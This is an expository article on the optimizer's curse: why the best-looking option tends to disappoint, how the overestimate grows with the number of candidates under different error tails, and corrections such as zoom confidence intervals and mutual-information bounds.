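# The optimizer's curse and how pessimism should grow with the breadth of search

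## Why does the best-looking option tend to disappoint?

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. This is the optimizer's curse. It appears wherever someone compares options by imperfect measurements and picks the one that scores best, such as when a firm ranks investment projects, a retailer tests versions of a web page, or a university department hires from a pile of applications. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Many economists and statisticians call it the "winner's curse", a term that began with auctions for oil leases.

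People can allow for the curse by subtracting a penalty from their estimates, either before choosing or before promising results to others. A sensible penalty depends on how noisy the estimates are and on the breadth of the search, which is the number $N$ of candidates compared.

### The set-up and a short proof

Suppose a decision-maker faces $N$ options. Option $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$, which nobody observes, and an estimate $V_i$, which equals the true value plus an error. Smith and Winkler think of the true value as the answer an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a 50,000-dollar consulting job when the full answer would cost millions. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the analyst could repeat the study many times, the estimates of option $i$ would average out to $\mu_i$. The decision-maker picks the option $i^*$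 with the highest estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes a few lines. Let $b$ be the option with the highest true value. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate of $b$, because it is the highest of all. The estimate of $b$ averages $\mu_b$, because it is unbiased. And $\mu_b$ is at least as high as the true value of whichever option won, because $b$ is the best there is. With $E$ for the average over all the errors that might have occurred,

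$$E[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}].$$

So the winner's estimate is too high on average, unless the same best option has the top estimate every time, in which case the estimate equals the true value on average. This holds whatever the shape of the errors, and whether or not they are independent or the same size for every option.

The winning option's estimate tends to be too high even when each option's estimate is unbiased. A decision-maker who settles on option 2 before seeing any results can expect its estimate to be right on average. But when the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, the choice depends on the errors. Overestimating an option makes it more likely to win, so the errors of winners average above zero, while the errors of losers, which nobody goes on to check, average below it.

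### Three options worth nothing

Two statistical terms help describe how large the effect is. The standard error is the typical size of the error in one estimate (for an unbiased estimate, the square root of the average squared error). A normal error follows a bell curve, with about 68% of errors within one standard error of zero and about 95% within two.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 1. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore means choosing the one with the largest of three random errors. The highest estimate is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

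The same result holds whatever true value the options share and whatever the standard error. If three treatments each add 10 points to a patient's score and a trial measures each one with a standard error of 4, the best-looking treatment will appear to add about 13.4 points on average, which is 0.85 standard errors too high. This overestimate grows with the number of options.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the estimates' errors tend to go in the same direction. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because at least one of the two is too high that often. If both estimates share the same error, as when two plans for one oil field rest on the same guess about how much oil is there, both are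 too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average.

Equal true values are in one sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. To see what happens when one option is better, Smith and Winkler set the true values at $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$, still with a standard error of 1. A simulation error made the figures in their 2006 article too small. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the separation $\Delta$ is 1, where the article had 0.22. It falls to 0.21 at a separation of 2 and to 0.07 at 3, where the best option wins 98% of the time and so depends little on luck. The correction matters in practice because a gap of one standard error between neighboring options is sizable, yet it removes little more than a third of the disappointment.

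### Inflation and regret

Disappointment can mean two things here. Inflation is the winner's estimated value minus its true value: how far the forecast was off. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the option chosen: how much the decision-maker lost by picking the wrong one. (Usage varies. Smith and Winkler's "expected disappointment" is average inflation, and Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the same thing.)

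Take three projects whose true values are 10, 8 and 5, with estimates of 9, 12 and 4. The second project wins. Its inflation is 12 − 8 = 4. Its regret is 10 − 8 = 2, since the first project was really the best. The remaining 2 is the amount by which the winning estimate, 12, exceeds the best true value on offer, 10. This always adds up:

$$\underbrace{V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}}_{\text{inflation}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mu_b-\mu_{i^*}}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_{i^*}-\mu_b}_{\text{winning estimate minus best true value}}$$

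The last term can be negative in a single case. If the second project's estimate had been 9.5, it would still have won, with an inflation of 1.5, a regret of 2 and a last term of −0.5. But the average of the last term cannot be negative, because the first half of the proof shows that the winning estimate averages at least $\mu_b$. Average regret is therefore never larger than average inflation.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, state this identity for experiments that compare treatments. They call inflation the "selective" winner's curse and the last term the "global" one. They point out that a manager deciding whether a new design will repay the cost of switching needs an accurate forecast, and so cares about inflation, while a manager who only wants the best design cares about regret, which depends on which option wins and not on its estimated value.

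The 2007 correction happens to illustrate the identity. The withdrawn figures match the identity's last term, the winning estimate minus the best true value, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the average regret. All amounts below are in standard errors.

| Separation of true values | Chance that the best option wins | Average inflation | Winning estimate minus best true value | Average regret |
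|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

(The last row carries a little simulation noise. Direct calculation gives an inflation of about 0.06 and a regret of about 0.05.)

Inflation falls steadily as the options' true values move apart, while regret rises and then falls. When all three options are equally good, inflation is at its highest, but regret is zero because no choice is worse than another. When the options are far apart, a mistake would do more harm, but mistakes are rare. Regret peaks in between, where the options differ enough for a mistake to matter but too little for the estimates to tell them apart reliably.

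In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) warns against treating the curse as evidence of bad decisions. His example is a decision tree, a diagram in which chance events lead to choices. An analyst who picks the better-looking of two options at every branch may be choosing as well as possible. The error comes when the analyst then averages the estimates for the chosen options and reports the result as the value of the whole tree.

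### Rare large errors and confidence bounds

Selection favors large positive errors, so the size of the curse depends on how often such errors occur. A normal error exceeds two standard errors on the high side about once in 44 cases, and three standard errors about once in 740. Many results hold for a broader family, the sub-Gaussian errors, whose large values are no more likely than those of a normal distribution of a stated width. Formally, an error $\varepsilon$ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with width $\sigma$ if $E[e^{t\varepsilon}] \le e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$ for every number $t$. The useful consequence is a limit on the chance of a large error:

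$$P(\varepsilon \ge x) \;\le\; e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Any error that has mean zero and always lies within a fixed interval belongs to the family, with a width of at most half the interval's length. One example is the error in an estimated success rate, since the estimate must lie between 0 and 1.

Turning the formula around shows that an error with width $\sigma$ exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ with a probability of at most $p$. Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, the power to which $e$ (about 2.718) must be raised to give a number. It grows very slowly. Each tenfold increase in the number adds only about 2.3, so $\ln 10$ is about 2.3, $\ln 100$ about 4.6 and $\ln 1000$ about 6.9. Because the error threshold depends on the square root of this logarithm, it rises only a little when $p$ becomes ten times smaller.

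A lower confidence bound is the estimate minus a penalty large enough that the true value is unlikely to lie below the result. If the error is normal and the penalty is 1.64 standard errors, the true value falls below the bound 5% of the time. Pessimism, in the technical sense, means choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest estimate.

The 5% failure rate holds for an option named in advance. With three equally good options and independent errors, the winner's bound fails whenever the largest of the three errors exceeds 1.64 standard errors, which has a probability of $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. The rate rises because the decision-maker picks the highest of three estimates, even though each estimate is as accurate as before. A penalty of about 2.12 standard errors brings the winner's failure rate back to 5%.

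### From oil leases to decision analysis

In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company won virtually everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the bill strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen later told AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that management had asked the research department to make sure it did not happen again. Capen and two colleagues, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, published their analysis in 1971, in which the phrase "winner's curse" first appeared. They reasoned that companies' estimates of the oil under a tract vary widely, and the winning company tends to be one that guessed too high. Their company's strategy was to bid about 30% of its own estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) confirmed the hypothesis with a formal model and extended it well beyond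 oil.

The auction version differs from the optimizer's curse in how an estimate is selected. In the optimizer's curse, a decision-maker has estimates for a list of projects and picks the highest. In an auction, companies bid on one tract that is worth about the same to all of them, and each has only its own estimate. The selection happens through the bidding, so a company learns that its estimate was probably the highest only by winning. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) traces the auction curse to an evaluator who does not condition on winning, which means considering what the tract is likely to be worth given that everyone else bid less.

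*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two ways the winner of an auction can suffer. The company may bid more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract may merely be worth less than the company estimated. Only the second is the optimizer's curse. The first also depends on how far below their estimates the companies bid. With more rivals, a company must bid higher to win, but winning is also stronger evidence that its estimate was too high, which is a reason to bid lower. Fully rational bidders would allow for this and never suffer the winner's curse.

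Real bidders often don't lower their bids enough to allow for the winner's curse. In an experiment that Thaler recounts, business students bid for jars worth $8 each. Their estimates averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01. In another experiment, groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money because people bid more aggressively in larger groups when they should have bid more cautiously. The field evidence is weaker. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler says this fits the curse but doesn't prove that anyone behaved irrationally.

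Work on selection without rivals began in corporate finance. Keith Brown observed in 1974 that if a firm considers many capital projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen 1992) cites a survey of financial officers at large American firms in which 80% thought the revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high, and many blamed deliberate exaggeration or inexperience. Selection alone could produce the same pattern among adopted projects, though this does not show that the forecasters were honest.

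J. Richard Harrison and James March generalized the point in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise". In Thaler's example, the more candidates a department interviews for a professorship, the better the person it hires, but the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler brought the idea into decision analysis in 2006. They suggested that repeated disappointment may be one reason executives distrust analysts' numbers, and proposed a Bayesian remedy that mixes each estimate with a prior expectation. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently studied the same bias in decision trees and published a year later.

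## How fast does the inflation grow with the number of candidates?

With three equally good candidates and normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is 0.85 standard errors too high on average. This inflation rises to 1.54 standard errors with ten candidates, 2.51 with a hundred, and 4.86 with a million. Each extra candidate adds less than the one before. With other kinds of errors, inflation can grow much faster or level off.

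In the simplest case, all $N$ candidates have the same true value and independent errors, so the average inflation is the expected value of the largest error.

### An upper bound

For normal errors, this average has no simple formula, but it has a simple upper bound. Let $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$ be the errors and $M$ the largest. Suppose each error is sub-Gaussian with width $\sigma$, which for a normal error is the standard error.

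The proof uses the moment generating function, $E[e^{t\varepsilon}]$, which is the average of $e$ raised to the power $t$ times the error. For a positive $t$, the exponential gives large positive errors far more weight than small ones, so the average depends heavily on how common they are. The argument has three steps:

1. The exponential curve bends upward, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). This gives $e^{tE[M]} \le E[e^{tM}]$.
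2. The quantity $e^{tM}$ is the largest of the $N$ terms $e^{t\varepsilon_i}$. All of them are positive, so the largest is at most their sum.
3. Each term averages at most $e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}$, by the definition of a sub-Gaussian error.

Together,

$$e^{tE[M]} \;\le\; E[e^{tM}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} E[e^{t\varepsilon_i}] \;\le\; N e^{\sigma^2t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

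$$E[M] \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{\sigma^2 t}{2}.$$

This is true for every positive $t$, so the best bound comes from the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The first term falls as $t$ rises and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, which gives

$$E[M] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

With 100 candidates and a width of 1, the best $t$ is 3.03, each term is 1.52, and the bound is 3.03.

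The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, as the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter 2023) points out, though correlated errors often produce less inflation than the bound allows. It also holds when the candidates' true values differ, because the winner's error can't exceed the largest error. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou 2016) extends the bound to selections of several winners. The average inflation of the top $m$ out of $N$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N/m)}$, so a shortlist of 10 from 1,000 applicants has the same bound as a single winner from 100.

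### How loose the bound is

For independent normal errors, the ratio of the bound to the true average slowly approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The exact averages below come from numerical integration, and all amounts are in standard errors.

| Candidates $N$ | Exact average inflation | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | Excess of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
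| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |

With two candidates, the formula gives 1.18, more than twice the true value of 0.56. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of computing these averages, calls the formula "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples" and provides a lookup table for up to 200 candidates. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study language models that write four new versions of their own instructions at a time and keep the one that scores best. They use the exact value of 1.03 because the formula would give 1.67.

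In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) urge people not to use the formula as an approximation unless $N$ is "fantastically large". They recommend the level that a single normal error exceeds with probability $0.56/N$, where 0.56 is $e^{-\gamma}$ and $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Any spreadsheet with an inverse normal function can compute it. It gives 2.28 at $N=50$, where the true value is 2.25, and 3.86 at $N=10{,}000$, where the true value is 3.85.

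The difference matters when someone uses the formula to decide which results to believe. DasGupta and colleagues simulated 10,000 measurements, 60 with a real signal about three standard errors high and the rest pure noise. A cutoff of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, or 4.29, caught about 6 of the 60 signals on average. A cutoff of about 3.8, which the largest of 10,000 noise errors exceeds half the time, caught nearly 14 but produced somewhat more false alarms.

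### Doubling the inflation

To leading order, inflation grows as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so it doubles when $\ln N$ quadruples, that is, when $N$ candidates become $N^4$. For example, it doubles from 10 candidates to 10,000, or from 100 to 100 million. The exact averages rise somewhat faster at first, doubling between 10 candidates and about 570, and between 100 and about 2 million.

A relatively small increase in measurements per candidate can offset a much wider search. If each estimate averages $n$ independent measurements, its standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound on inflation is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. Quadrupling the measurements per candidate therefore keeps the bound the same when $N$ is raised to the fourth power. The total number of measurements still rises enormously, almost entirely because there are more candidates.

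### Other tails

How fast the inflation grows depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large positive errors become rare. As a rule of thumb, for most kinds of error, the largest of $N$ errors is usually near the level that a single error exceeds with probability $1/N$, because on average one of the $N$ errors lies above that level. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives the precise version. If the level rises with $N$ so that the average number of errors above it approaches $\tau$, the chance that none exceeds it approaches $e^{-\tau}$. For the $1/N$ level, $\tau=1$, so the largest error falls short of it about 37% of the time.

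For normal errors with a standard error of 1, the rule gives roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ again.

If errors have an exponential tail, the chance of one exceeding $x$ falls like $e^{-x/s}$, where $s$ is a scale. The rule then gives $s\ln N$, so inflation grows with $\ln N$ rather than $\sqrt{\ln N}$, and squaring the number of candidates doubles it. For a heavier tail, where the chance falls like $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, inflation grows like $(\ln N)^2$.

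A power-law tail with index $a$ is one where the chance of exceeding $x$ is approximately $c\,x^{-a}$ when $x$ is large, for some constant $c$. With an index of 3, errors twice as large are only eight times as rare throughout the tail. Setting the chance equal to $1/N$ gives $x=(cN)^{1/a}$. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) multiplies this level by $\Gamma(1-1/a)$ to get the average, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This factor is 1.35 for an index of 3. The inflation therefore grows as $N^{1/a}$, with no logarithm. With an index of 3, eight times as many candidates double the inflation, whether the search starts from a hundred or a million.

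By contrast, inflation levels off when errors have a ceiling, because the largest error can only approach that ceiling. How soon this happens depends on how common errors near the ceiling are. If errors are spread evenly over an interval centered on zero, ten candidates bring average inflation to 82% of its maximum. Leveling off takes far more candidates on a test of 20 pass-or-fail questions where each candidate has an even chance on every question. The largest possible overestimate is 50 percentage points, or 4.5 standard errors, but it requires a perfect score, which has a probability of about one in a million. Inflation therefore grows much as it would with normal errors until the search reaches roughly a million candidates, and then it levels off.

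### When only the standard error is known

An analyst may know the standard error and nothing else about the errors. The question is then how large the average inflation could be under the least favorable distribution. Two papers in the same issue of a statistics journal found the answer for independent errors: Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, and Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*. The limit is

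$$E[M] \;\le\; \sigma\,\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard error. For large $N$ this is close to $\sigma\sqrt{N/2}$.

A short proof describes each error by its rank. Let $x(u)$ be the value below which a share $u$ of all errors fall. The largest of $N$ independent errors has rank $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$. The errors average zero, so subtracting 1 from this density changes nothing in the average:

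$$E[M]=\int_0^1 x(u)\left(Nu^{N-1}-1\right)du \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\int_0^1\left(Nu^{N-1}-1\right)^2du} \;=\; \sigma\,\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the factors' root-mean-squares. It becomes an equality when $x(u)$ is proportional to $Nu^{N-1}-1$. For 100 candidates and a standard error of 1, the error is then between −0.14 and 0 about 95% of the time and otherwise positive, reaching as high as 14. The average inflation is 7.0 standard errors, compared with 2.5 for normal errors.

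Dependence between errors can increase the inflation. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, give the upper limit under any dependence as $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$, a result they trace to Arnold and Groeneveld. They also describe a case that reaches this limit, in which one random candidate has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$ and every other candidate has an error of $-\sigma/\sqrt{N-1}$. Exactly one candidate is then badly overestimated in every search, and it always wins. With independent errors, some searches would have no such candidate, and others would have two or three, of which only one could be chosen.

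These limits are pessimistic in that the worst distribution changes with $N$. If the error distribution stays fixed and the average of $|\varepsilon|^p$ is finite for some $p\ge1$, average inflation grows more slowly than $N^{1/p}$. With a finite variance, we can take $p=2$, so average inflation grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$. The general result is P. J. Downey's, and Correa and Romero (2021) give a short proof in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum*.

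### The growth laws side by side

Every error distribution in the table has a standard error of 1. The exponential example has the same tail on both sides. The power-law example is Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3.

| Type of error | Growth for large $N$ | Candidates needed to double inflation | Average at $N=100$ | Average at $N=1{,}000{,}000$ |
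|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform) | approaches a ceiling | impossible near the ceiling | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Normal | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | $N^4$ | 2.51 | 4.86 |
| Exponential tails | proportional to $\ln N$ | $N^2$ | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Power law, index 3 | proportional to $N^{1/3}$ | $8N$ | 3.6 | 81 |
| Worst case, independent | $\sqrt{N/2}$ | $4N$ | 7.0 | 707 |
| Worst case, any dependence | $\sqrt{N}$ | $4N$ | 9.9 | 1,000 |

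At 100 candidates, the normal, exponential and power-law figures are within about one standard error of each other, so an analyst who wrongly assumed normal errors would underestimate the inflation, but not severely. At a million candidates, the same mistake could make the forecast wrong by a factor of 17.

### Three families of extremes

Averages of many independent errors tend toward a normal distribution, almost regardless of what the single errors look like (provided their variance is finite). The largest of many errors has a similar theorem, named after Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. Shift and rescale the largest error suitably as $N$ grows. If its distribution settles into any shape at all, the shape belongs to one of three families. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, summarize which errors lead where:

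- Light tails, such as those of normal errors, lead to the Gumbel family.
- Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family.
- Errors with a ceiling usually lead to the Weibull family.

These three families are special because taking a maximum again doesn't change their shape. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) proves this for the Gumbel family in one line. A Gumbel error is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, so $N$ independent ones are all below $x$ with probability $(\exp(-e^{-x}))^N = \exp(-e^{-(x-\ln N)})$. The maximum therefore has the same distribution, moved up by $\ln N$. The maximum of $N$ Fréchet errors has the same distribution as one of them, stretched by a factor of $N^{1/a}$. For Weibull errors, the distribution of the maximum shrinks toward its ceiling.

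Power-law errors also make inflation less predictable, because stretching the distribution widens its spread. Two equally broad searches can therefore have very different inflation. With the $t$ distribution in the table, the average inflation in a search over a million candidates is 81, but the median is 67. For tails so heavy that the mean is barely finite, the average can depend mostly on very rare cases. Correa, Mallmann-Trenn and Romero (2025), in *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics*, found in simulations that the gap between the largest and second-largest draws grew quickly with $N$, while their ratio stayed roughly constant in 99% of trials. For normal errors, Nobel shows that the spread of the maximum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln N}$, so in a wide search almost every winner is overestimated by about the same amount.

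The extreme-value family alone doesn't determine how fast the inflation grows. Normal and exponential errors both belong to the Gumbel family, but the inflation grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$ for normal errors and like $\ln N$ for exponential ones. Normal maxima also approach the Gumbel shape very slowly, which is another reason to use exact values when they are available.

### Why tails are hard to check

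The inflation from searching a million candidates depends on errors that occur about once in a million estimates, and few analysts have anywhere near that many past estimates with known true values.

Suppose an analyst has the errors from 200 cases. We would expect about three of them to be more than three standard errors from zero, whether the errors have the exponential tails of the table or the power-law tails. The two distributions differ clearly only much farther out. Errors beyond ten standard errors occur once in about 1.4 million estimates with exponential tails, and once in about 2,400 with power-law tails. So the analyst could rarely tell from 200 cases whether to expect an inflation of 10 or of 81.

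Measuring inflation over a modest range of candidate counts is little help in identifying its growth law. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes a straight line in $\ln N$ fitted to the exact average maximum of 2 to 300 normally distributed candidates. The line accounts for 98.9% of the variation, even though growth proportional to $\ln N$ is the law for exponential tails, not normal ones. Extended to a million candidates, the line gives an inflation of 6.1 standard errors, but the correct value is 4.9.

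Some errors, called "sub-gamma", behave like normal ones up to a point and like exponential ones beyond it. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives a bound of $\sqrt{2v\ln(2N)}+c\ln(2N)$ on the largest absolute value among $N$ such errors, where $v$ describes the normal-looking middle and $c$ the exponential tail. If $c$ is small, the first term is larger in a narrow search, but the second becomes larger when the search is wide.

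Averaging many measurements makes the middle of the error distribution look more normal, but if the single measurements have a power-law tail, their average has one too, with the same index. The tail starts farther out, where it is even harder to see.

Some large errors come from mistakes rather than sampling noise. Suppose a misplaced decimal point makes one investment proposal in 10,000 look ten times as valuable as it is. A check of 200 past proposals would almost certainly miss this error, and the reported standard errors would not reflect it. A search over a million proposals would include about a hundred with the error, and the winner would very likely be one of them.

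## Which candidates count when many are alike or plainly worse?

A search over 10,000 candidates can inflate the winner's estimate about as little as a search over five or six. This happens when the candidates' errors are strongly correlated. Candidates that are clearly worse than the best also add little to the inflation. The effective breadth of a search is the number of independent, equally good candidates that would produce the same average inflation as the actual set.

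### Correlated errors

Suppose all candidates are equally good, every error is normal with standard error $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has the same correlation $r$, between 0 and 1. Each error then splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own:

$$\varepsilon_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,\eta_i\right),$$

where $Z$ and the $\eta_i$ are independent normal variables with a standard error of 1. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so it has no effect on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Selection acts only on the candidates' own parts. The average inflation is therefore $\sqrt{1-r}$ times what it would be with independent errors.

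With 10,000 candidates whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the expected largest error is √(1 − 0.9) × 3.85, or 1.22 standard errors, where 3.85 is the value for 10,000 independent candidates. This is between the values for five independent candidates (1.16) and six (1.27).

| Candidates $N$ | Effective breadth at $r=0.5$ | Effective breadth at $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 16 | between 2 and 3 |
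| 10,000 | about 190 | between 5 and 6 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | about 10 |

For very large $N$, inflation grows as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{1-r}$ gives $\sqrt{2\ln N^{1-r}}$, so effective breadth grows roughly as $N^{1-r}$. Correlation slows this growth but stops it only when the errors are identical.

*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) uses a similar simplification for investment strategies. If the correlation has a convenient form, an analyst can transform the problem back to one with independent errors without changing which strategy ranks first.

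The shared error can still make every forecast wrong, as with the two plans for one oil field. Choosing among the candidates doesn't increase that error, so a penalty for search breadth won't correct it.

### Candidates that are far behind

In Russo and Zou's simulations of 1,000 candidates, 999 were equally good and one was better by one to four standard errors. The inflation fell as that candidate's lead grew. Direct calculation gives an inflation of 3.24 standard errors with no lead and 1.09 with a lead of four, so the effective breadth at that lead is between four and five candidates.

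Even so, the best candidate wins only 76% of the time, because the largest overestimate among its 999 rivals typically exceeds three standard errors. It would win 99.8% of the time against a single rival four standard errors behind. Whether a candidate is plainly worse therefore depends on how many others are equally far behind.

An analyst who wants a confidence interval for the winner doesn't know the true gaps, so the cautious solution is to divide the error allowance equally among all candidates. For 90% confidence with 1,000 candidates, each gets an allowance of 0.01%, and the winner's interval extends 3.89 standard errors to either side of its estimate, compared with 1.64 for a candidate named in advance.

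Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that spends most of the allowance on close competitors. It works as follows:

1. Consider any possible list of true values for all the candidates. Let $\Delta_j$ be how far candidate $j$ is behind the best one on the list.
2. Give each candidate a margin equal to $r_\alpha$ or $\Delta_j/2$, whichever is larger. Choose the smallest $r_\alpha$ for which there is at most a 10% chance that any estimate misses its true value by more than its margin.
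3. Keep the list if all the actual estimates fall within their margins, and reject it otherwise.
4. The interval for the winner runs from the lowest to the highest true value that it has on any list that survives.

A candidate that is far behind gets a wide margin, which its error almost never exceeds, so it uses up almost none of the 10%. Half the gap is enough because the candidate cannot overtake the best one if its error stays below half the gap and the best candidate's error stays within the smaller margin $r_\alpha$. This smaller margin is the full correction for $N$ candidates when all true values are equal, and it shrinks to the ordinary margin for a single candidate when one is far ahead of all others.

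Zrnic and Fithian prove that one worst-case list is enough for each possible value of the winner, so there is no need to check every possible list, which would be infeasible. They also give a faster, slightly more cautious algorithm. To find the lower limit, it starts with the full correction $r$ and looks at the candidate with the lowest estimate. If that candidate is more than $4r$ behind the winner, the algorithm drops it, deducts a small amount from the error allowance, recalculates $r$ for the remaining candidates and repeats. The factor of four allows for a winner overestimated by $r$, a rival underestimated by $r$, and a true gap of $2r$ between them.

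With 1,000 candidates, $4r$ starts at 15.6 standard errors. If 990 candidates are 20 standard errors behind and the other nine are close to the winner, the margin falls from 3.89 to 2.58, the same as for a search over ten. If all 999 rivals are 20 behind, it falls to 1.64. But if all 999 are only 10 behind, the lower limit keeps the full correction, although none of them had a realistic chance of winning. To stay safe under any dependence between errors, the method ignores some gaps that are plainly large enough to matter.

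An analyst who knows how the errors are correlated can simulate them jointly to get tighter intervals. If the errors are also normal, Zrnic and Fithian find that a different method, "hybrid" inference, is usually the most powerful, though it loses some of its advantage when many candidates are clearly worse.

They also applied the zoom correction to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. With models ranked by win rate, the full correction left nine that might really be the best, and the zoom correction left six. With models ranked by Bradley–Terry score, a measure of strength that accounts for the opponents, the full correction left two and the zoom correction left one.

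### How much the choice depends on noise

Russo and Zou's main theorem replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how strongly the choice depends on the errors. Let $T$ be the chosen candidate and $p_i$ the probability that the analyst chooses candidate $i$. The uncertainty about the choice before anyone sees the data is its entropy,

$$H(T)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Let $H(T\mid V)$ be the average uncertainty that remains once all the estimates $V$ are known. The difference, $I(T;V)=H(T)-H(T\mid V)$, is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates. Because the true values are fixed, the estimates vary only through their errors, so the mutual information measures how much noise goes into the choice. If every error is sub-Gaussian with width $\sigma$, then

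$$\left|E[V_T-\mu_T]\right| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;V)}.$$

Learning which candidate won changes the expected value of its error. For a sub-Gaussian error, shifting the mean by $d$ requires at least $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of information. Averaged over the possible winners, this information is at most $I(T;V)$, so the average of $d^2$ is at most $2\sigma^2 I(T;V)$ and the average of $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(T;V)}$.

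Three cases follow directly:

- **A choice fixed in advance.** The estimates have no influence on the choice, so the mutual information and the bias are both zero.
- **The highest of $N$ equally good candidates with independent, identically distributed errors.** Each wins with probability $1/N$, so $H(T)=\ln N$. The estimates determine the winner completely, so no uncertainty remains. The mutual information is $\ln N$, and the bound is the familiar $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.
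- **A random pick from the top $m$ of these candidates.** The entropy is again $\ln N$, but even someone who knows all the estimates can't tell which of the top $m$ the analyst will pick. The remaining uncertainty is $\ln m$, so the mutual information is $\ln N-\ln m=\ln(N/m)$.

The bound also falls when one candidate is ahead. In the example with 1,000 candidates and a lead of four standard errors, it drops from 3.72 to 2.09, which is still almost twice the true inflation of 1.09.

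Even a very wide search may cause no bias. Suppose biologists measure thousands of molecules in blood samples, pick the one whose level varies most between patients, and report its average level. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample average is independent of the sample variance. The choice is therefore independent of the errors in the averages, and the reported average is unbiased however many molecules the biologists measured.

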